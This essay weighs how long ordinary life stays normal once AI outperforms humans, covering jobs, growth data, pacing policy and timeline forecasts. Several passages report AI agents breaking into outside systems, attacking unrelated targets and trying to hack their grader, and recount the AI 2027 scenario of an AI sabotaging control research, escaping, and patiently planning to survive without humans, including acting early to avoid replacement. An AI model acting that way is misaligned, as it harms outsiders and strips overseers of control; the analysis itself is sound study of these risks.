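Mathematicians have had the most direct experience of working with AI that can outperform them. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all responded before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, and before the Riemann proof.

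The people most worried about AI may have been the most likely to answer, and those who expect to leave their careers may not do so. Even if they all left, employment statistics would hardly change, because most would find other work. Unemployment among Americans with a degree was only 2.6% in October. Still, giving up the career they trained for would disrupt their ordinary lives.

Young people's private lives have changed more widely. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether AI made them lonely or lonely people turned to AI. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so for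 most of them AI has been an addition to human company.

The most visible physical change is the construction of data centres. The largest in operation in September 2026 was Colossus 2, which xAI built in Memphis. Epoch AI estimated that its computers could draw 946 megawatts, about as much as 790,000 average American homes use. The AI boom has also created factory jobs, which may be its clearest effect on American employment so far. American manufacturers added 101,000 jobs between December 2025 and October 2026. They added 19,000 of those in October, including 7,000 at makers of computers and electronics. Rainey attributes manufacturing's further job gains in November partly to AI investment.

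### Why the statistics could miss real change

GDP counts what people pay for, so it leaves out most of the value of a free chatbot. If a student replaces a $50 tutoring session with a free AI and learns just as well, the student is better off, but measured output falls by $50. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to estimate this missing value by asking Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. With 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, or a third of one percent of GDP. People aren't very good at answering such questions, but the value has presumably grown since then, along with the number of users.

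Improvements in quality are also hard to count. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists using AI caught more cancers, but a statistical office that counts scans would record no extra output. Similarly, time-use surveys count an hour of homework the same way even if an AI did most of the thinking.

Official data also arrive late, and some are later revised or never collected. The US government first put third-quarter growth at 3.4% and raised it to 4.3% four weeks later, a revision larger than most estimates of AI's total effect on growth. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the preliminary figure for productivity growth over the year was 0.3 points below the revised one. No household survey exists for October 2025 because the federal government was shut down. The payroll study ends in June 2026 and the industry records end in 2025, so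 neither provides much evidence about the effects of the models that solved the hardest problems in mathematics.

Employment also reacts slowly even when firms change their plans at once. Suppose a share $s$ of a firm's staff leaves every year and the firm has always replaced them. If it cuts hiring by a share $c$ and dismisses nobody, its staff after $t$ years, as a share of the original number, is

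$$(1-c) + c(1-s)^t.$$

If a fifth of a firm's staff leave each year and the firm halves its hiring, its workforce is still 90% of its original size after one year and 76% after three, even though half the openings disappeared immediately. In practice the decline would be slower, because people hold on to their jobs when few others are available. Economists have called the present American labour market "low hire, low fire", and in such a market the number of people in work is a poor guide to how hard it is to find a job.

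### Why the statistics could overstate AI's role

High interest rates are the main rival explanation for weak hiring. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the slowdown to borrowing costs and inflation, an explanation that doesn't depend on AI. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, when interest rates were low, and American tax rules made software developers more expensive to employ from 2022. Congress reversed most of that change in July 2025.

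Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to rates. The decline among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI stayed at 18%, and a decline persisted when they left out technology firms and computer occupations. Interest rates and the technology slump are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but Meng and Chen, using a different measure, could not rule out an effect of interest rates. A general hiring freeze also does the most harm to people who don't have a job yet, so some harm to young people would be expected even without AI.

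Growth figures raise a different problem, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone finds a good use for it. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision partly to AI construction and software investment. This spending is evidence that companies expect AI to be valuable, but not that it has made anyone more productive.

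Even as spending, its effect is smaller than it looks. GDP includes investment but subtracts imports:

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M,$$

where $C$ is consumer spending, $I$ investment, $G$ government spending, $X$ exports and $M$ imports. If a company builds a $10 billion data centre with $6 billion of chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $6 billion, and American GDP rises by only $4 billion. The economist James Hamilton made this point on Econbrowser in October. AI investment was making a big contribution, he wrote, but much of it went on imported goods, so the net effect was more modest.

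Productivity figures can also be misleading. Productivity rose at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, because output grew while hours worked didn't change. Firms often get more output from their existing staff when demand rises faster than they can or want to hire. A shrinking labour force would make this likely even without AI.

### Which tests of normal life 2026 still passes

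Life passes the loose tests of normality from the first section if it is recognisably the same, and the strict ones if AI has not affected it.

| Area | Loose test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Passed. 59.3% of American adults were in work in October, well within the range of the past fifty years | Doubtful. Between 9% and 18% of workers in Dixon's poll reported losing, finding or advancing in a job because of AI |
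| Output | Passed. Business output grew by 2.6% in a year, with no slump | Passed so far, though the latest quarter was much faster |
| The day | Passed. The average private-sector working week was 34.4 hours, compared with 34.2 a year earlier | Failed in countries where most people use AI, and among the young |
| Public institutions | Passed. Courts, schools, elections and payments still work | Failed. In 2025 two American federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft faulty orders |
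| Physical safety | Passed. No AI disaster has approached the scale of a war or pandemic | Uncertain. Families have sued AI companies over individual deaths, but a rise in the total would be hard to detect |

The range in the employment row depends on how many people gave more than one of the three answers. The strict test for daily life depends on what counts as relying on AI. Bengio and colleagues counted weekly users, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week could manage without it.

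By the loose tests, ordinary life in the United States is still normal and isn't close to the thresholds. The shortfall in employment among young workers gives some idea of how that could change. If two-fifths of American workers are in exposed jobs, and the 19% shortfall spread from the youngest of them to all ages, employment would fall by about 7.6%, assuming nobody found other work. The share of adults in work would drop from 59.3% to about 55%, a level seen in the past fifty years only in the first months of the pandemic. Among workers in their early twenties, the 19% shortfall developed over three and a half years without mass layoffs.

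## What could end the gap suddenly, and whether deliberate delay can prolong it

Job losses on that scale would take years, and statistical offices would detect them early. The gap could also end with the arrival of world-destabilising AI ($W$), which could be much more sudden because some kinds of harm require very little adoption.

### How much adoption each route needs

A cyberattack using AI requires almost no wider adoption of AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because banks, hospitals and power companies have already connected their computers to the internet. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world within hours and did about $10 billion of damage. Wider adoption can even reduce this danger, since defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers find them.

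It is less clear that a cyberattack alone could overturn the world's political order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even $500 billion would be less than half a percent of what the world produces in a year. To overturn the political order, an attack would have to do something worse, such as cutting off a large country's electricity for months while engineers tried to restore it. But Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing as AI improves.

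A single group with access to AI might be able to engineer a disease, but it would also have to do difficult laboratory work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money in the early 1990s, and its attempts at biological weapons still failed. AI could supply some of the expertise such a group lacks. Once a disease was spreading, the slow steps that Teslo describes would delay the defence much more than the attack. Covid-19 reached most countries within a few months, well before any vaccine was ready.

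Mass persuasion depends most on adoption, because an AI can't persuade people who never talk to it. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to AI, but changing a government through its voters usually means waiting for an election, and the other parties would have AI too. Persuading a few powerful people, as Kokotajlo imagines, could be much quicker. If they all worked at the AI's own company, the AI would need no outside users.

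A state or company could gain decisive power by adopting AI thoroughly in one organisation, such as an army or an intelligence service. Nuclear weapons are the clearest precedent. The United States used atomic bombs in 1945, nine years before a nuclear power station first supplied a public grid. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. But it employed more than 100,000 people, and the United States did not gain control of the Soviet Union during its four years as the only nuclear power. A country with much better AI today would still face rivals with nuclear weapons.

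An AI acting against human control could use any of these methods. The main dispute is whether it would first need robots and factories that could keep it running without people.

### AI 2027 and the patient takeover

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, is the best-known account of an AI takeover. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. In one, the race between companies and countries continues, and in the other, OpenBrain slows down.

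By early 2026 in the story, a model called Agent-1 helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. Late that year the company releases a cheaper version. The public sees a rising stock market, a bad year for junior programmers and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington. The US Defense Department wants to use AI more, but its purchasing rules slow it down. In January 2027 OpenBrain is still training Agent-2, which already triples the pace of algorithmic progress. The company's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to copy itself to other computers and avoid detection, a danger nobody could learn about from employment or growth figures.

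Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, retold the rest in August 2026 in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. China steals OpenBrain's model early in 2027, and AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within about a year. Staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. An employee resigns and leaks a memo about these signs to the New York Times, which is how people outside the company learn of the danger. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down.

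If the committee votes to continue, the AI doesn't kill most of humanity until 2030. Lifland explains that the AIs are in no hurry and want to be almost certain they could survive on their own first. An AI needs electricity and working chips, so if it got rid of people before robots could repair power lines and build chip factories, it would soon stop running. It also loses little by waiting while people trust it and keep giving it more control.

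In *AI 2027*, therefore, life stops being normal before everyone dies. From 2028, robots build more robots, and everybody can see the economy changing. But the gap closes before this industrial boom, when an AI first has the power to overthrow governments, which probably happens by the end of 2027.

The patience of these AIs is one of the less certain parts of the scenario. An AI that expected its developers to replace it with a different model in three months might act early, even with a poor chance of success. Lifland also said that any specific detail, such as the AI's exact goals, is unlikely to be right. The scenario gave 2027 as the most likely single year for these events, but said they could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower. So far, AI research seems to be ahead of the scenario. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the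 real speed-up from AI five months ahead of it, if a recent METR estimate for Anthropic is right.

### Smith's conditions for defeating humanity

Noah Smith's account requires far more physical change. In Asia Times, he bets that AI could already take control of the planet if it had three things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of everything needed to produce AI. He doesn't think AI would have to be better than people at every task. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, yet humans took over the planet.

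AI might acquire memory and autonomy without anyone outside the industry noticing, but people would notice robots and automated production, because machines would have to run mines, power stations and chip factories. Many people would have changed jobs by then, so diffusion ($D$) would probably have ended normal life before AI met all three conditions.

Smith suggests restricting at least one of the three if people want to keep control. That would work only if AI couldn't take control without the restricted one, and Smith bets only that all three together would be enough. An AI without robots could pay people to do physical work or trick them into it, as many criminals already do over the internet. Lifland and Smith both describe what an AI would need to manage without humans, but overthrowing a government requires less. A general with an obedient AI would have no reason to wait for robots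 that could replace humanity.

### What the 2026 incidents showed

In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while they were being tested. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Cotra helped to write, describes how AI agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Amodei adds that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

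OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and other companies began checking their own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) revealed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the models had reached the internet because an outside test environment was misconfigured. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was supposed to have internet access.

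Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, but the search left some transcripts out. When Anthropic checked those in August, it found a fourth break-in, from January, in which one of its models had broken into someone else's computers. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff notice the warning signs and the public doesn't, but Anthropic's own staff didn't know about this break-in for about seven months.

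The incidents are strong evidence that AI can harm outsiders before anyone has bought it, but weaker evidence that it could destabilise the world. Anthropic had removed the safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do, and a model with hacking tasks and no safeguards is more likely to break into something than one writing a marketing report. Amodei worries about what happens if later models are far more capable but no better behaved. He could be wrong about how quickly that will happen, but the agents' behaviour at Hugging Face gives him good reason to worry.

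### Restricting release

Governments and companies can delay either the release of a powerful model or its development. Restricting release makes it harder for criminals to use the model, but it doesn't change when the model first exists, so $W$ stays the same. The restriction may make $D$ later, because most firms will have only weaker models to adopt. Ordinary life may then stay normal for longer while the danger inside the laboratories grows as fast as before.

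The mildest restriction is to vet the users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available but has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. This gives defenders a head start, but only until someone else releases an equally capable model without the safeguards. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Amodei is right, the head start will usually last less than a year.

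The US government has mostly acted on model releases too. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

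The export-control action showed that a government can take a model away from customers very quickly. But that doesn't by itself stop the developer from using the model for research. Similarly, when officials see a model 30 days before release, its developer may already have been using it for months to help build its successor.

Some AI company employees want to go further and keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently, and others want to stop training new models entirely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debate spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The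 attack on Hugging Face supports this, because the models that carried it out were still internal.

Keeping models internal could also leave the public unaware that the gap is widening. The Riemann proof came from an unreleased version of Claude, and people learned how capable that version was because Anthropic published the result. If companies kept such results to themselves, everyone else would have to judge AI by released products, and might think progress had stalled when it was actually at its fastest.

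Outside inspectors could reduce this problem. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every leading company. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies also publish audited figures on how they use their computing power. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. With such figures, outsiders could see a sudden shift from serving customers to research, even if the company released no new models.

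### Delaying capability

Both leading American companies have also slowed development itself. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act as people intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

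In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, although six weeks is a long time in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The estimate is the median result of simulations using AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed the training run and not the rest of its research. Its researchers can keep working with the models they have, and the new model can include whatever they discover before January. The company mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given them. Suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days then costs about two and a half days of progress:

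$$42 \times 0.06 \approx 2.5.$$

If the model would have made research 50% faster, the same delay would set research back three weeks. Lifland thinks the group's result is slightly too low.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much the delay would set Anthropic back. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another set of models and would use the time and chips for later stages of training, in which case it would lose little by delaying. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would slow it down more.

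Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making AI more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law eventually require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A short wait for every model can have a larger effect than one long delay, because it slows the process by which each model helps build the next.

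| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research: 2 weeks. Top-expert-dominating AI: 4 weeks |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research: 2 months. Top-expert-dominating AI: 3.5 to 5 months |
| Limit research on capabilities to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion: about a year |

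All these figures come from AI Futures Project and are very uncertain. The estimates for waiting periods also assume that every small improvement has to wait, but a company might argue that a minor update doesn't count. Gould and Bostock used the group's model to study superintelligence instead in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They attribute the modest effect to researchers carrying on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

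In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the measures he has adopted would add far less time than that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing to 85. The comparison fits the numbers, but Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and a company that has practised a short wait could lengthen it more easily.

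### OpenAI's proposed limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

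OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th piece of a text before seeing it, its perplexity over $N$ pieces is

$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}.$$

An agreement could forbid companies to train models with a perplexity below some figure. A model has a perplexity of 10 if it gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten.

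Companies could cheat on this measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical brilliant model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite and it would pass any limit. An auditor would catch this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also think that later training, which the limit would not prevent, may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

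Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, a company that then broke the agreement could train its next model as though it had three times as many chips. The resulting jump in capability would erase much of the delay. They still support the proposal because a temporary delay is useful and an agreement could later restrict algorithms too.

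### How long a delay could last

A delay of several years would probably need China's cooperation. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement, resuming slowly if the talks failed. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that this lead is not fixed, because slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less advanced models and algorithms to copy or steal.

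A Swift Centre panel of forecasters thought a long delay unlikely, giving a 19% chance that deliberate slowing would delay top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by a year or more, according to Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. Oscar calculates that including the panel's forecasts makes the AI Futures Project's median date seven to nine months later.

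AI Futures Project wants governments to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (July 2026). Even if governments succeeded, ordinary life might not stay normal until then, because firms would keep adopting the AI that already existed and reorganising their work around it. They would have about fourteen years, compared with the twenty years in which American factories made most of their switch to electric motors.

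## Numerical forecasts of how long the gap will last

Most published forecasts approximate the gap by estimating the time between two milestones, such as AI that can do most office jobs and AI that does them. Each forecaster picks different milestones. Scott Alexander's forecast is the best place to start because he gives separate odds for the two ways the gap can close. He published it in Astral Codex Ten on 11 June 2026, a few weeks before AI settled the Jacobian conjecture and five months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

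### Alexander's odds

Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He puts the chance that it exists at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the time from AGI to each of three later events.

| Event | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no figure |
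| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI passes the point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

He bases his ten years for diffusion on the personal computer, which by his count took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves that figure because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage. AGI could also do the work of the IT department that a firm would otherwise have to hire. Almost all the probability he puts beyond ten years comes from regulation, though he notes that regulation delayed even Waymo by only about five years. He gives no 75% figure because he thinks other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

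He expects AI to pass the top geniuses sooner. In many fields AI went from worse than a child to expert within a few years, and the distance from expert to genius is shorter, as it was in chess and Go. Separate systems would count, such as a physics AI better than Einstein and a music AI better than Mozart. Passing the geniuses might take longer if AI learns less easily where there are few human examples, or if it keeps making absurd mistakes in otherwise brilliant work.

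Astral Codex Ten covers the point of no return in much less detail. Alexander calls his number a "hand-wavey attempt" to multiply some of his other numbers. An AI could reach that point by becoming able to eliminate humanity immediately, or by controlling so much of the government and economy that people could no longer change course. He thinks the easiest route is superhuman persuasion, which might come before either wide adoption or full superintelligence.

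### Combining the two endings

The gap stays open only if neither ending has come. Let $a$ be the chance that diffusion has ended normal life by a given year, $b$ the chance that AI has passed the point of no return, and $c$ the chance that both have happened. The chance that the gap is still open is

$$1 - a - b + c.$$

Alexander gives the same odds for both endings, 25% at three years and 50% at ten, so $c$ is the only unknown. It equals $ab$ if the endings are independent, $a$ if they always happen together, and zero if they never both happen within the period.

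| Years after AGI | Endings independent | Endings fully overlap | Endings never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% | 0% |

The zero arises because two events with a 50% chance each use up all the probability if they can't both happen. Full overlap is probably nearer to what Alexander believes. He thinks the point of no return probably requires either superhuman AI that has spread widely or a much stronger superintelligence that has spread to some unknown degree. So in many of the futures where AI has passed that point within ten years, it would also be doing a lot of the office work. The median time until the first ending is ten years with full overlap and between four and five years if the endings are independent.

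### Why these are not yet forecasts of the gap

Alexander measures the gap from the arrival of AGI, which he thinks is as likely as not to come after 2034. By the loosest meaning of "smarter than humans", the gap had already opened by November 2026, so his intervals leave out the years in which AI can prove famous theorems but can't do most jobs.

We can add those years back by combining his AGI dates with his intervals. If we assume that probability is spread evenly within each of his ranges and that the two endings are independent, a gap that opened in November 2026 has about a 67% chance of still being open at the end of 2036. The chance is 79% if the two endings overlap fully and 58% if they don't overlap at all. All three figures are probably a little high, because we assume that neither ending can come before AGI.

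He measures the gap from AGI, which is too early for the strictest meaning of "smarter", AI that beats the top geniuses in nearly every field. At his median, such AI arrives four years after AGI, while diffusion takes ten, so the gap is about six years. Diffusion could also finish first, in which case there would be no gap.

His end dates are also late, because life would probably stop being normal well before AI did half of all knowledge work. Suppose knowledge work makes up two-fifths of all jobs. If AI did a fifth of that work, it would displace 8% of workers, and if none of them found other jobs, employment would fail the loose test. At a steady rate of takeover, AI would reach that fifth four years into Alexander's ten. Adoption usually starts slowly, which would make the date later, and if displaced workers found other jobs, employment might never fail the test.

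The point of no return is a late date for the other ending, the arrival of world-destabilising AI. Such AI could exist years earlier, because it includes systems that people can still switch off.

Alexander's intervals also leave out a third possibility, that a scare could end the gap without mass adoption or a takeover. He separately gives a 50% chance that, before AI passes the point of no return, an AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as the September 11 attacks or Covid in March 2020 did. Covid stopped ordinary life within weeks, but a near-disaster might cause a lot of fear and change few routines.

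Anyone who cares only about daily routines has reason to lengthen these forecasts. Alexander estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity, given how much effort companies now put into safety. In the other 80% of cases, shops and schools might stay open for years after the gap closes.

### The AI Futures Project's shorter intervals

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects the later stages to go much faster. It usually forecasts the time from the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's coding staff, to superintelligence. In December 2025 it published Eli Lifland's estimates of a 30% chance that this interval lasts less than a year and a 60% chance that it lasts less than three years, which put his median at a little over two years. The group's model, with his inputs, gave only 26% and 43%. He raised the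 three-year figure more because the model leaves out AI that designs and makes chips or automates the wider economy. These take longer than improving software, but they could matter a lot if takeoff lasted more than a year.

With Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, the model gives an interval of about one year, according to Lifland's comparison of their forecasts, which AI Futures Project published as part of its discussion of the model. Changing only the rate at which AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments, from Kokotajlo's value of 3.0 to Lifland's 2.1, lengthens the interval to 1.75 years. In August 2026 Lifland raised his value to 2.3 after seeing a forthcoming test of AI's research judgement. But AI Futures Project also began to allow for the time it takes to train each new model, which slowed takeoff in both forecasts.

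Some of these numbers are reasonable judgement calls rather than measurements. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model produced too many very long takeoffs because it leaves out faster chip production, so he capped the time from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case research has slow steps that the model omits.

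The group has also compared its scenario with actual events. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, preliminary data suggested 75%, which would shorten the takeoff to sixteen months. This is a weak check on takeoff speed because they measured the pace while people still did most of the research.

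The newest forecast expects powerful AI much sooner. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat every top expert would arrive before 2028. Alexander had given a 25% chance of a weaker kind of AI by 2027. If AI that beats every top expert is enough to destabilise the world, the group's figures imply a 35–65% chance that a gap that opened with the Riemann proof will close within about thirteen months.

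Much of this change came from one estimate. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$). Before the estimate, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. But METR said it would not be surprised if the total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. If AI was responsible for 80% of it, the speed-up from AI would be roughly 1.2x to 2.4x ($1.3^{0.8} \approx 1.2$ and $3^{0.8} \approx 2.4$), and a value near the bottom of that range would be much less surprising given the model's earlier forecast.

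Besides METR's estimate, the group used two sources from Anthropic to forecast when AI will replace all researchers. Extrapolating the company's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating what staff say about their productivity gives mid-2028. Neither method accounts for AI speeding up the trend, which would make both dates earlier, but staff may be exaggerating, which would make the second date later.

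These forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. In 2025 the AI Futures Project's improvements to its model pushed its dates for full coding automation back by three to five years, a bigger change than new evidence had caused. In December 2025 Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would come by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that he and Kokotajlo then both moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier in a single quarter. By November 2026 Lifland expected a harder milestone to arrive in 2027. Someone who had planned around his December median would have lost at least four and a half years of expected preparation time in eleven months.

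### Surveys of researchers

Surveys gather far more opinions, but they are easy to misread as forecasts of the gap. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year difference is not an estimate of how long adoption would take, because respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe the later milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

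The two answers are hard to reconcile. A job is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job too. The way the survey asked the questions may explain much of the difference. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents considered particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had hard cases in mind. Sarma and colleagues report that wording alone can shift answers about a single milestone by ten to fifteen years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every job moved 48 years earlier.

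The 2022 edition, which researchers answered before ChatGPT appeared, had more direct questions about takeoff. Respondents were told to assume that machines could already outperform people at every task, and then estimated how soon machines would be vastly better than people at all professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 60% within thirty. Respondents also gave a 20% chance within two years, and 80% within thirty, that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. AI researchers in 2022 therefore expected a much slower takeoff than Alexander or Lifland does now. Some of their forecasts are probably out of date, since the same population was badly wrong about mathematics.

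### Dates from prediction platforms

People on prediction platforms expect AGI much sooner than the survey respondents do. In December 2025, AI Futures Project cited an even chance of AGI by 2030, based on combined forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions. That is four years earlier than Alexander's median, though the platforms define AGI differently. Sarma and colleagues note that even forecasts for AGI defined to include robotics had moved from about 50 years away to about five.

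It is tempting to subtract one median date from another to get the length of the gap, but this can go badly wrong. Imagine a forecaster who considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | AGI arrives | Superintelligence arrives | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2048 | 20 years |
| B | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| C | 2045 | 2046 | 1 year |

The median dates, 2035 and 2046, are eleven years apart, but the median interval is one year. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the interval directly, as Alexander and Lifland did, or publish how the two dates depend on each other.

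### Economists' growth forecasts

Forecasts of economic growth give rough dates for the end of normal life under the loose test, which counts life as normal while a rich economy grows by less than about 5% a year. Charles Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13% by 2040, and the blog Bayesian Investor predicted at least 30%. If growth starts at 2% and rises by the same proportion every year, it passes 5% in about 2033 on the way to 13%, and in about 2031 on the way to 30%. The two forecasts therefore differ by only about two years on when the loose test would fail, despite their very different growth rates for 2040.

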